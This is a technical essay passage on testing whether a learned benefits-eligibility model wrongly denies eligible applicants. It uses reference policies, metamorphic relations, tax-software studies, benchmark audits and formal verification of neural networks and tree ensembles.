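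An R that is too lenient is easier to notice than one that is too strict, because it flags lawful denials as violations and someone who investigates them will probably find the error. Excess strictness produces no flags to investigate.

The misreading does more harm if the agency uses it as a deny clause that overrides the model. With "deny if y > L(h)" in place, the system denies all 16,008,000 cases even if M decides every one correctly.

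In October 2026 Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured how often people and language models make this mistake. They removed the formal rules from the documentation of five public access-control policies, leaving only the prose. One of the researchers and three language models then turned each prohibition they found in the prose into a deny clause. A clause was wrong if it would refuse even one request that the full policy grants, and a program checked every clause against the policy for such requests.

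Some clauses misread the written policy. For example, "The author of an item can read it" does not imply that nobody else can. The researchers therefore counted separately the clauses that faithfully transcribed an explicit restriction, such as a sentence containing "only" or "except". Between 50% and 70% of these were still wrong.

| Author of the clauses | Faithful clauses that were wrong | Rightful grants withheld, E-Document | Rightful grants withheld, Workforce |
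|---|---|---|---|
| Human researcher | 16 of 23 | 51.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 | 70.2% | 78.0% |

The last two columns show how much the system would have refused of what each policy grants if someone had installed an author's whole list unchecked. Only two of the five policies, E-Document and Workforce, had explicit restrictions in their prose, so the error rates may not carry over to other kinds of document. The human author had also seen the results of the check, but the language models had not, and they made the same kind of mistake.

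Of the 137,454 wrongly refused requests that the researchers traced, another rule in the policy allowed 97%. For example, one sentence in E-Document reads "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices," but a later rule lets auditors at the same bank read invoices. A clause that denies invoice access to everyone outside sales therefore wrongly refuses the auditors. The word "only" applied to one part of the document, whereas the policy grants a request if any rule allows it. Restricting each clause to the organisation in its section heading repaired only 11 of 79 wrong clauses.

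For the household rule, the check looks for a case where y > L(h) and R approves. The household of three with an income of 2,700 dollars and medical costs of 300 dollars is such a case, so the clause fails. The corrected clause is "deny if y > L(h), and either e = 0 or y − m > L(h)". R approves no case that meets this condition.

The researchers' program checked every possible request, because a random sample can miss small errors. Checking the human author's clauses took about a tenth of a second on a 2014 laptop.

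This check needs a correct formal policy to compare the clauses with. The access-control policies had one, but a benefits agency may have only the manual. The agency can check deny clauses against R, but if R itself lacks the medical-cost route, the check won't catch the faulty clause.

### Vague criteria and a third answer

Some criteria have no exact meaning to encode. Medicare pays for care that is "reasonable and necessary", and doctors can disagree about whether a particular treatment qualifies. Sergot and colleagues faced the same problem with "good character". Their program gave conditional answers, for example, that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

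When the written policy contains a vague term, R can return a third answer, *undetermined*. R approves if the applicant qualifies under every reasonable reading of the term and denies if the applicant fails under every reasonable reading. Otherwise the case is undetermined, and a denial by M does not count as a violation.

Suppose the household rule let people subtract only "reasonable and necessary" medical costs. The encoder could divide the costs into c, which any official would accept, and d, which officials might dispute. For a household with an elderly or disabled member, R would then

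- approve if y − c ≤ L(h)
- deny if y − c − d > L(h)
- otherwise return undetermined.

A household of three with a disabled member has an income of 2,700 dollars. If it has 300 dollars of accepted costs, R approves it. If it has 100 dollars accepted and 200 disputed, it qualifies only if the disputed costs count, so the case is undetermined. If it has 50 dollars accepted and 50 disputed, it is over the limit whether or not the disputed costs count, so R denies it.

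A case can also be undetermined because lawyers disagree about it. In one of Vernie and Grabmair's scenarios, a company sells police a system that infers people's race from their faces. Eight encodings of the EU's AI Act split evenly on whether the Act prohibits this, and the European Commission and civil-society groups also interpret the relevant exception differently. Encoding only one side's interpretation in R would treat a contested reading as settled law.

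An agency could exploit the third answer, because it makes the bound easier to meet. If the agency declared all medical costs disputable, R would clearly approve only 104,084,016 cases, and a model that ignored medical costs would pass again. One remedy is to narrow the disputed range, for instance with a published list of accepted costs, and to have someone other than the agency decide what remains in it. This is better than treating every undetermined case as an approval, which would count some lawful denials as violations. Criteria that a Medicare insurer has lawfully published also narrow the disputed range for coverage decisions, though the insurer writes those itself.

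### Wrong answers in published tests

Many tests of language models skip R and store an expected answer for each case, but those answers can also be wrong. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases.

Some stored answers conflict with the policy. On one line of the form in a tax benchmark, the taxpayer must subtract credits from tax and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that produced the answers left out that last step. In one case it carried forward −1,090 dollars and calculated a refund of 387 dollars, when the taxpayer owed 703. Correcting this error changed 27 of 300 expected answers. Gemma 4 31B's score rose from 195 to 220 with no change to its responses.

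Other answers depend on information that the model cannot see. In ShARC, a benchmark about applying rules in conversation, two records share the question "Do I qualify for this benefit program?", the rule, and the description of the applicant. The expected answer is "No" in one record and, in the other, a question about whether the applicant is Native American, a condition of the rule. The only other difference is a hidden note stating that the applicant is not. A denial in such a case might be right or wrong on the visible facts, so a test of the strictness bound should treat it as undetermined or show the model the missing fact.

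PolicyGuardBench, a test of whether web agents broke a policy, has the same fault on a larger scale. It contains 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. In the stricter version's test set of 11,545 records, any model that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 labels.

A reference program can also be wrong and still give the right answer on its test case. In another tax benchmark, a woman supports her father and can claim a 2,000-dollar exemption for each of them. The program counted the father twice and left out the woman, which still gave the correct total of 4,000 dollars. The same code would give no exemption to a taxpayer with no dependants. An encoder who checks R only against final answers could miss this kind of error, so the sample should include cases that use each rule on its own.

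Sometimes the policy allows more than one answer. In a separate analysis, Xiao and Cai examined a benchmark on fraudulent web traffic whose policy makes suspension the default for medium-risk accounts but lets investigators issue a warning instead. The benchmark's stored answers for these accounts include 50 suspensions and 39 warnings, so a model can lose marks for a decision the policy permits.

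Xiao and Cai relied partly on language models to read the policies and had no legal experts. They chose benchmarks they could inspect, and their counts are not estimates of how common such errors are.

### Why not approve whenever the rules approve?

If R can run on a computer, the agency can run both R and M on every case and approve if either one approves. This seems simpler than testing, and the combined system is never stricter than R because it approves every case that R approves.

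For the household rule, the agency should do this. R is a few lines of code with four numbers as inputs. The agency would still want to log the cases in which R overrules M, to see what M got wrong. The override must be the last step, since a deny clause or fraud filter that runs after it could refuse the applicant again.

However, the override depends on R being accurate. If R lacks the medical-cost route, the override reverses none of the 16,008,000 denials that a model ignoring medical costs would make. If R is too lenient, the override leads to payments to households that do not qualify.

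The override also depends on the facts it receives. Suppose a household of three with an income of 2,700 dollars sends in a medical bill for 300 dollars, and the software that reads documents records 30. The household then appears to be 170 dollars over the limit. R denies it, M may deny it too, and the override does nothing. The same problem may have affected Marie Noon in Michigan, whose attorney thinks the state's system failed to identify her as disabled. If so, correct rules would still have denied her.

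Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati prove a limit on this kind of error for a layer that enforces denials, and the same reasoning works for approvals. Let q be the share of truly eligible people for whom R does not return "approve" when run on the extracted facts. The combined system approves all the other eligible people, so it wrongly denies at most a share q. It reaches that limit only if M denies all the eligible people R did not approve. If extraction errors hide the eligibility of 30 of 1,000 eligible people and M denies 20 of the 30, the system wrongly denies 2%, within the limit of 3%. Finding q requires a test that starts from the original documents and compares the final decision with the correct one.

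When a partial rule leaves R undetermined, the override does not apply and M decides alone. M could then reject disputed medical costs because of a pattern it learned from old files. In other cases, experts can decide individual applications, but nobody has encoded the general rule. The bound still applies there, and a tester can compare M with the experts' decisions on a sample, but there is no program that can apply the rule to new applicants.

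An outside auditor, a regulator or an applicant's lawyer usually cannot add an override. An insurer may refuse to install one or claim to have one already. The outsider can only examine the system's decisions and look for a denied case that qualifies for approval under the rules.

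## Metamorphic relations: tests that need no known right answer

An outside auditor often has no reference policy to run, and asking an expert about every case is expensive. Without a known right answer for a case, the auditor cannot tell whether the learned policy's decision is correct. Software testers call this the *oracle problem*.

*Metamorphic testing* avoids the need for a known right answer by comparing a system's answers with each other. According to Terragni's *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed it in 1998. The tester takes a *source case*, changes it in a specified way to get a *follow-up case*, runs the system on both, and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. For example, someone testing a sine program may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that it equals the sine of 1.3 + 2π. If the program gives clearly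 different numbers for the two, it has a fault, even though the tester doesn't know which number is wrong.

A *metamorphic relation* is the rule that links the change to the expected comparison. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, use this general form, for two or more inputs:

if A(x₁, …, xₙ), then B(M(x₁), …, M(xₙ)).

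A is a condition on the inputs, such as "x₂ is x₁ with a lower income", and B is a condition on the outputs, such as "x₂ does no worse than x₁".

### Five relations for the household rule

The household rule approves if y ≤ L(h), or if e = 1 and y − m ≤ L(h). Some changes to a case can only make these conditions easier to meet, and others do not affect them.

| Change to the source case | Effect on the rule's conditions | How the follow-up must fare |
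|---|---|---|
| Lower income | y and y − m both fall | No worse |
| Larger household | L(h) rises by 500 dollars per extra person | No worse |
| Higher medical costs, with e = 1 | y − m falls | No worse |
| e changes from 0 to 1 | The medical-cost route opens and the other route stays open | No worse |
| Different wording or field order | None | The same |

"No worse" means that if M approves the source case, it must also approve the follow-up.

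Suppose M is the model from earlier that is wrong only for households of three with an elderly or disabled member, incomes from 2,651 to 2,750 dollars and medical costs from 251 to 350 dollars. M approves the source case, a household of three with a disabled member, an income of 2,700 dollars and medical costs of 240 dollars. M denies the follow-up case, which differs only in having medical costs of 300 dollars. The relation fails because the household lost its benefit by having 60 dollars more in medical bills. The tester can find this failure without knowing the income limit.

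A failed relation does not always mean that M is stricter than R. It does here, because R approves the household with 300 dollars of medical costs. But M might also approve a household of three with no elderly or disabled member at an income of 2,900 dollars and deny it at 2,800. R denies both, so M is inconsistently lenient but not stricter than R. Someone therefore has to check the denied case against the written rules, but only for pairs that fail.

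The relations must also come from the rules, not from common sense. "A lower income must not lead to a worse outcome" holds for the household rule but not for the US earned income tax credit, which at first grows as a worker earns more. Language models can draft relations from policy documents, but Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of 93 studies, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, that some of these drafts sound plausible but are wrong.

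### Sixteen relations for US tax software

Tax software has a severe oracle problem because working out one person's correct tax return takes legal and accounting expertise, and real returns are private. Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, therefore used metamorphic relations to test OpenTaxSolver, a free program for preparing US returns. They tested the versions for tax years 2018 to 2021.

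With legal and tax experts, they drew 16 relations from documents of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The relations cover deductions for older and blind people, the earned income credit for low- and middle-income workers, the child tax credit, education credits, and itemised deductions. Let F(x) be the refund the program calculates for filer x, which is negative if the filer owes money. One relation is:

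if x and x′ differ only in age, x is 65 or over and x′ is under 65, then F(x) ≥ F(x′).

Other relations require equality. In 2020, for example, married people who filed separately could not take the earned income credit, so claiming it should not have changed their refund. The researchers updated the relations for each year's law, including the credit's income limit, which rose from $56,844 in 2020 to $57,414 in 2021 for the couples in these tests.

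A random search generated the test pairs by altering a starting filer at random to get a source case, then altering that case as the relation allowed to get a follow-up. A pair failed if the two refunds violated the expected comparison by more than a tolerance of 1. After a failure, the search continued from the source case with the largest error so far, since similar cases might have larger errors. If a pair passed, the search tried more follow-ups from the same source, up to 90. By the study's statistical test, 90 passes in a row are very strong evidence that at least 95% of that source's follow-ups pass.

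Each relation got ten 15-minute runs. The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every relation that applied to them, but the 2020 version failed seven of the 16 and the 2021 version failed six. The table gives average counts per run.

| What should hold | Failed pairs, 2020 | Failed pairs, 2021 | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married, filing separately: claiming the earned income credit changes nothing | 16,381 of 19,936 | None (the law had changed) | Too lenient |
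| Joint filers over the income limit: claiming the earned income credit changes nothing | 18,258 of 18,258 | 16,556 of 16,556 | Too lenient |
| Married, filing separately: claiming an education credit changes nothing | 15,744 of 19,596 | 15,886 of 16,989 | Too lenient |
| Joint filers with incomes of 180,000 dollars or more: claiming an education credit changes nothing | 18,166 of 18,193 | 16,494 of 16,528 | Too lenient |
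| Medical expenses up to 7.5% of income change nothing | 15 of 36,160 | 5,508 of 27,348 | Too lenient |
| Joint filers with incomes up to 160,000 dollars: a larger education credit does not reduce the refund | 33 of 18,096 | 33 of 16,492 | Too strict |
| Joint filers: itemising deductions above the standard amount does not reduce the refund | 10 of 36,235 | 8 of 32,363 | Too strict |

In 2020 the program lacked two eligibility checks for the earned income credit, so it gave the credit to married people who filed separately and to couples whose income was too high. In 2021 the law began to allow the credit for separate filers, so the program passed the updated relation even though no one had fixed the code.

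To explain the failures, the researchers trained decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, to separate the failed pairs from the passed ones. Each pair became one row with two copies of every field, one for the source and one for the follow-up. The tree for separate filers showed that the program wrongly gave the earned income credit unless income was below 16,720 dollars and the refund was below about 80 dollars. In another tree, the medical-expense failures came from filers who had expenses above 13,487 dollars and chose to itemise, an option new in the 2020 version.

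They also trained trees on records of which loops and branches ran, and the trees pointed to particular lines of code. A learned policy has no such lines, but trees built from the input fields would still work. They could show, for example, that the failures involve only disabled applicants with small medical bills.

In all the large faults in the table, the software was too lenient. The few failures in the strict direction occurred where the refund was close to zero, and the researchers attributed them to numerical approximation. The study shows that the method finds real faults, but the study offers little evidence about wrongful denials. Undue credits can still harm filers, since a US court has held that accidental misuse of tax software is no defence against penalties.

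Someone testing only the strictness bound would drop most of the equality relations, because they catch leniency that the bound allows. The household rule also has such a relation, since R ignores medical costs when e = 0, so changing them should not change the result. A model that subtracts medical costs for every household fails this test even though it never breaks the bound.

### Relations over more than two cases

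Comparing two cases shows whether an outcome moves in the right direction, but not whether it moves by the right amount. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that taxes all income at a flat 12%. Under the law used in the paper, a single person pays 10% on the first 11,600 dollars and 12% on the next band, so someone with an income of 20,000 dollars owes 2,168. The faulty program charges 2,400, but it still satisfies the relation that a person with a higher income must not pay less tax, because its tax also rises with income.

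Their remedy compares how fast the output changes across three cases. In one test, the incomes are 35,000, 40,525 and 48,000 dollars, and the tax rate rises from 12% to 22% at the middle income. Correct software adds 12 cents of tax per extra dollar between the lower two incomes, and about 18 cents on average between the lowest and the highest. A flat-rate program fails because it adds the same amount per extra dollar in both ranges.

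These tests are part of Synedrion, a team of language-model agents that writes tax software from IRS documents. One agent turns the text into structured rules, others write and review the code, and a metamorphic agent looks for pairs or triples of cases that break a relation. The reviewing agent uses these counterexamples to repair the code.

Each program's score is its share of correct answers on test cases with known results. The table shows the lowest score among ten programs on the hardest task, the taxation of retirement payments.

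| Model behind the agents | No metamorphic agent | Two-case relations | Relations over more cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 83% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 86% | 93% |

The models are old, and the improvement was smaller for the stronger ones. The extra testing also increased the text the models processed on this task from about 111,000 tokens (word fragments) to 450,000.

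A similar relation exposes a fault in the household rule that comparing pairs of cases cannot. The model in an earlier example learned an office's habit of ignoring medical costs below 400 dollars. It satisfies all five relations, since raising a household's medical costs never turns its approval into a denial. But a tester can also find the highest income the model approves at several levels of medical costs. For a household of three with a disabled member and medical costs of 100, 200 and 500 dollars, R approves incomes up to 2,600, 2,700 and 3,000 dollars, so each extra dollar of costs raises the cut-off by one dollar. The model's cut-offs are 2,500, 2,500 and 3,000 dollars, so the first increase in costs has no effect and the second raises the cut-off by 500 dollars instead of 300.

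A model would pass even this test if it set every income limit 500 dollars too low but applied the rest of the rule correctly. Its limits would be 2,100, 2,200 and 2,500 dollars, so the differences between them would still be correct.

### A model that denies everyone passes

Suppose M denies every application. Each relation in the household table requires the follow-up either to do no worse than the source or to get the same answer. A pair of denials satisfies either requirement, so M passes every possible test while denying all 120,092,016 whole-dollar cases that R approves. Metamorphic relations of this kind therefore cannot establish the strictness bound by themselves.

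Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" website tells households whether they are likely to be eligible for public benefits. *Metamorphic Debugging for Accountable Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and Trivedi, 2024) describes an audit by Nel Escher and Nikola Banovic, who wrote their own version of the state's rules and compared its results with the website's on households drawn from census data. The website rated every test household ineligible for subsidised child care, although at least 4.6% were potentially eligible. Testing a relation such as "a household with a lower income must not fare worse" would not have revealed this error, because every household got the same answer.

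A less extreme model that never subtracts medical costs also satisfies all five household relations, yet it commits 16,008,000 violations. More generally, a system can pass such relations while ignoring a provision, because it treats the people the provision was meant to help the same as everyone else. A US official's review of tax programs for 2005 found that several had no questions about special relief for victims of Hurricane Katrina. Those programs would probably have satisfied the relation "a hurricane victim must do no worse than an otherwise identical filer", because both filers would have received the same refund.

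Cho and colleagues used questions with known answers to measure how often this kind of agreement hides errors in language models. In about 27% of their tests, the relation held even though the model's answer to the source case was wrong. When the source answer was wrong, the follow-up answer was often wrong in a similar way.

### How far one known eligible case reaches

A tester can fix this by adding cases known to be eligible and requiring M to approve them. These *anchor cases* can come from worked examples in the policy manual, from appeals that applicants won, or from experts who have decided individual applications. The tester needs only a few of them and does not need a program that applies the whole rule.

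Take the household of three with a disabled member, an income of 2,700 dollars and medical costs of 300 dollars. Suppose an expert confirms that it is eligible, and M approves it. The relations then extend that approval to other cases. Lowering the income, adding people to the household or raising the medical costs must not turn an approval into a denial, and neither may any combination of these changes. So if M satisfies the relations everywhere, it approves every household with

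- an income of 2,700 dollars or less
- three or more people
- an elderly or disabled member
- medical costs of 300 dollars or more.

That is 2,701 × 6 × 1,701 = 27,566,406 cases, or about 23% of the cases R approves. The anchor gives no information about households of one or two people, households without an elderly or disabled member, or people with smaller medical bills.

This anchor exposes the model that denies everyone, the model that never subtracts medical costs and the model that ignores costs below 400 dollars, because all three deny it. An anchor with an income of 2,900 dollars and medical costs of 500 dollars would not expose the third model, which would approve it, satisfy all five relations and still wrongly deny 638,400 cases. The best anchors are therefore cases that only just qualify. Each way of qualifying needs its own anchor, including qualifying through small medical costs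 and through large ones.

The figure of 27.6 million also depends on M satisfying the relations for every pair of cases, but testing covers only a sample. Suppose the anchor has an income of 2,700 dollars and medical costs of 200 dollars, and M is the model with the small faulty region. M approves the anchor, which lies just outside that region. Of the 29.2 million cases the anchor should reach, M wrongly denies 5,000, or about one in 5,800. If a tester tried 90 random follow-ups, as in the tax study, all of them would pass about 98% of the time. To be certain that M approves every case the anchor should reach, someone has to prove that M is *monotone*, meaning it never moves towards denial when a case improves and all else stays equal.

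### False alarms when cases are written in prose

A tester can change exactly one thing in a case that is a row of numbers, but this is harder when the case is a written file. For example, a tester might ask a language model to reword "She pays 300 dollars a month for medication" and get "She has paid 300 dollars for medication". The new sentence may describe a single payment, so a decision policy that approves the original file and denies the reworded one might be right both times, but the test would still report a failure.

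Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research on language software, such as "a paraphrase must get the same answer", and implemented 36 of them. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, judging whether one statement follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and identifying how two things in a text are related. On average, 18% of the tests reported a failure.

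People then inspected 937 of the reported failures and judged about 62% to be real faults and the rest false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), from the same project, reports that the share of inspected failures that were false alarms ranged from zero for some combinations of relation and task to 70% for others.

The most common cause of false alarms was a change to the input that altered its meaning too much or too little. For example, a relation that adds spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile. The other main cause was the comparison of outputs, where the software that judged whether two free-text answers meant the same thing sometimes failed to match two ways of saying "unknown". Tests of approve-or-deny decisions should mostly avoid this problem, because the set of possible outputs is fixed. When the task was to judge whether one statement follows from another,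 which has only three possible answers, the inspectors found no false alarms from comparing outputs.

All three models are old, but their false-alarm rates were similar, and many of the false alarms came from the way the tests were built. Testing a newer model on the same altered files would not remove those false alarms, although a better model might rewrite the files more accurately.

*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that tries to prevent changes in meaning. The method starts with a reasoning problem written both in English and as a logical formula. It changes the formula in a way that provably preserves its meaning, then uses a language model to translate the result into English. This avoids mistakes such as replacing "car" with "vehicle", after which "I own a car" no longer follows. Zhou, Li and colleagues generated 76,298 pairs from 20 relations and tested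 a sample of 3,091 on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The models still gave inconsistent answers to equivalent problems, and an audit of the reported failures suggested that few were false alarms.

A tester of case files can do something similar by starting from the facts. For the household rule, a template could turn the four numbers into a short written file, so that raising the medical costs from 240 to 300 dollars changes only that figure. But such files are tidier than real ones, which may contain doctors' letters and contradictory dates, so tests on real files are still necessary. Someone also has to read the altered text whenever a pair fails.

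Rerunning a failed test does not reliably separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests until each had run ten times, and only 28% failed every time. Among the failures that people had inspected, 21% of the real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a faulty change to the input. Those false alarms persist because the altered text means something different, so a model that reads it correctly will give a different answer from the original on every run.

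## Proving the bound for a trained model

An agency that has a coded reference policy and the trained model's parameters can ask a solver whether any violation exists, much as Zelkova does for two written access policies. The query lists everything that must be true of a violation:

- the case lies in the agreed range
- R approves it
- M's score for the case follows from M's own arithmetic
- the score is below M's approval threshold.

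A case that meets all four conditions is a violation. If the solver reports that there is no solution, the bound holds for every case in the range.

A *sound* verifier never certifies a false property. A *complete* one always settles the question, given enough time.

A mistake in the query can also produce "no solution". Suppose M takes incomes in thousands of dollars and the encoder enters R's limit of 1,500 dollars as 0.0015. R then approves almost nobody, and almost any model passes. The encoder can catch this by dropping the last condition and asking for the highest income that R approves.

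### One ReLU unit

A *ReLU network* is a neural network built from linear steps and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Consider people who live alone and are neither elderly nor disabled, so h = 1 and e = 0. If u is their monthly income in thousands of dollars, R approves when u ≤ 1.5. Network A has one ReLU unit and approves when its score is at least 0:

score of A = 0.7 − ReLU(u − 0.5).

A unit with input z and output r is always in one of two phases, for which Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *PEREGRINN*, give these constraints:

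- on: r = z and z ≥ 0
- off: r = 0 and z ≤ 0.

The full query for A is therefore:

- 0 ≤ u ≤ 1.5
- z = u − 0.5
- (r = z and z ≥ 0) or (r = 0 and z ≤ 0)
- 0.7 − r < 0.

The last line requires r to be above 0.7, so the unit must be on and u must be above 1.2. The solver might return u = 1.4, which represents a person with an income of 1,400 dollars. R approves this person, but A denies them with a score of −0.2. A wrongly denies every whole-dollar income from 1,201 to 1,500.

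A more popular encoding, according to Xu, Vaughan and colleagues (2021), in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, gives each unit a variable a that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. If z always lies between a negative number lo and a positive number hi, these constraints have the same effect as the two phases:

- r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z
- r ≤ hi × a
- r ≤ z − lo × (1 − a).

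The constraints force r = z when a = 1 and r = 0 when a = 0. This turns the query into a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and all the constraints are linear. The solver can then minimise the score to find the worst violation. For A, the minimum is −0.3, at an income of 1,500 dollars.

For the full household rule, a solver that treats household size as a real number may return a household of 2.5 people. Running a separate query for each of the 16 combinations of h and e can prevent this. R's condition is y ≤ L(h) when e = 0 and y − m ≤ L(h) when e = 1. The second condition includes everyone who qualifies on gross income, because medical costs are never negative.

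### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests to a case and ends at a *leaf*, which holds a score. A *tree ensemble* adds up or averages the scores of many trees. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) checks models of ground movement against physical rules. It encodes an ensemble's score as nested if-then-else expressions.

Suppose M decides cases for households of three with a disabled member by adding two trees, and approves if the total is at least 0:

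- tree 1: if y ≤ 2,500 then 1, else −1
- tree 2: if m ≥ 400 then 1, else −0.5.

The total is negative only if income is above 2,500 dollars and medical costs are below 400. The solver therefore searches that region for a case with y − m ≤ 2,500. It could return the household from earlier examples, which has an income of 2,700 dollars and medical costs of 300.

If tree 2 split at 1 dollar instead of 400, M would deny only households with incomes above 2,500 dollars and no medical costs, assuming whole-dollar amounts. R also denies all of those households, so the query would have no solution and the bound would hold. M would also approve a household with an income of 7,000 dollars and 1 dollar of medical costs.

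The solver always terminates on formulas of this kind, but it may take too long to be useful. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* cites earlier work, on a related property, that scaled to ensembles of 800 trees.

### Bounding a network's score

Solvers that try every combination of phases become slow as networks grow, so most current verifiers first calculate a lower bound on the score over the inputs that R approves. If that bound is at least 0, there is no violation.

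Network B adds a second unit to A:

score of B = 0.7 − ReLU(u − 0.5) + 2 × ReLU(u − 1).

The simplest method, *interval bounds*, finds the range of each term separately. For incomes that R approves, ReLU(u − 0.5) and 2 × ReLU(u − 1) both lie between 0 and 1, so the lower bound on the score is 0.7 − 1 + 0 = −0.3. This bound is inconclusive because it combines two extremes that never occur together. ReLU(u − 0.5) reaches 1 only at u = 1.5, where 2 × ReLU(u − 1) is also 1.

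Splitting the range at u = 1 and using the linear form on each side gives a proof:

- For u from 0 to 1, the second unit is off. The score is 0.7 up to u = 0.5 and then 1.2 − u, so it is at least 0.2.
- For u from 1 to 1.5, both units are on. The score is 0.7 − (u − 0.5) + 2(u − 1) = u − 0.8, which is also at least 0.2.

The minimum is 0.2, so B approves everyone in this group whom R approves. The split alone would not have been enough on the upper half, where bounding each term separately still gives −0.3. The proof works because it combines the terms in u before taking the minimum.

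B also approves every higher income. The bound allows its score to keep rising beyond u = 1, and the score reaches 6.2 for a person with 7,000 dollars a month, compared with 0.7 for a person with no income.

*Bound propagation* carries linear expressions through the network instead of separate ranges. It replaces each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. For incomes that R approves:

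- ReLU(u − 0.5) ≤ (2/3)u
- ReLU(u − 1) ≥ s(u − 1), for any slope s from 0 to 1.

With s = 0, the lower bound on B's score is again −0.3. With s = 1/3, it is 0.7 − (2/3)u + (2/3)(u − 1). The terms in u cancel, leaving about 0.03. This is positive, so a well-chosen slope proves the bound without any splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier α,β-CROWN automatically improves its bounds in small steps.

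In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) build hard tests by exploiting the weakness of bounding units separately. One of their constructions subtracts ReLU(s + c) from ReLU(s + b), where b is larger than c. The difference is never negative, but a verifier that bounds the two units separately may calculate a negative lower bound. These errors add up over many such pairs.

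### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, verifiers split the problem into smaller ones, a method called *branch and bound*. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out the standard version, which works like this for the strictness bound:

1. Calculate a lower bound on M's score over all the cases R approves.
2. If it is positive, stop, because the property holds.
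3. If it is negative, choose a ReLU unit and create two subproblems, one with the unit on and one with it off.
4. Repeat the calculation on each subproblem, and split again where necessary.

The bound holds once every subproblem has a positive minimum. If a subproblem still has a negative minimum after the verifier has fixed every unit, the bound does not hold. Many tools also start by looking directly for a counterexample, since finding one ends the search.

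Splitting B's second unit into its phases is the same as splitting the income range at u = 1. Verifiers can also split the input ranges directly, which works well for models with few inputs.

Each extra unit doubles the number of subproblems in the worst case, so 20 units have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of phases. But most of these combinations may be impossible. Xu and colleagues trained a network with two inputs and 20 units and found that it divided the input range into only 91 regions. The network is a single linear formula inside each region. Their algorithm moves from each region to its neighbours until it has checked them all, and can stop as soon as it finds a violation.

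Ren and colleagues observed that the calculated minimum usually rises with each split, so a verifier can skip several splits and then search for where the minimum becomes positive. This reduced average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 image-classifier problems.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The annual verification competition runs all the tools on hardware of equal cost. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN won by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. These are some of its results:

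| Benchmark | Networks | What the property covers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 inputs, 300 units | Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions, over ranges of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve | 2 to 6 inputs, 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | Safety of a controlled system over its whole range of states | 12 of 12 |
| safeNLP | 30 inputs, 128 hidden units | Rewordings of a known sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
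| VGGNet16 | 138 million parameters | Small changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
| ViT | Transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
| Challenging Certified Training | Image classifiers | Small changes to one image | 38 of 60 |

ACAS Xu and Cersyve are the most relevant to a small benefits model, because they have few inputs and their properties cover wide ranges. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved them all within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

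The VGGNet16 result is weak evidence about whether a verifier could prove the strictness bound for a network of that size. Each VGGNet16 problem covers only small changes to the pixels of one image, while the bound covers every case that R approves.

The query language has also improved. The competition's older format could not express linear arithmetic constraints such as y − m ≤ L(h), so one benchmark needed an extra layer that copied the network's inputs to its outputs. A version released in 2026 removes this limitation. It also allows a property to involve more than one network, so an agency could use an older model as R.

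### Wrong answers from verifiers

A method that is sound in theory can still be implemented incorrectly. Ladner and colleagues counted wrong answers or missing counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and an early version of Agate had 955. Agate's developer attributed its count partly to a late bug in how the tool wrote out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

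Wrong proofs are harder to detect than wrong counterexamples, since anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. On the ViT benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so the benchmark could not show whether ACT's extra proofs were correct. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

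Troxell and colleagues addressed this by building networks whose correct answers they could derive mathematically. They tested five verifiers on these networks and found several problems with numerical tolerances and a bug in a popular tool. An agency can similarly test its verifier on A and B, or on its own model with a violation deliberately added. It can also run a second, independently written verifier. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal for the competition is to have proofs that other software can check.

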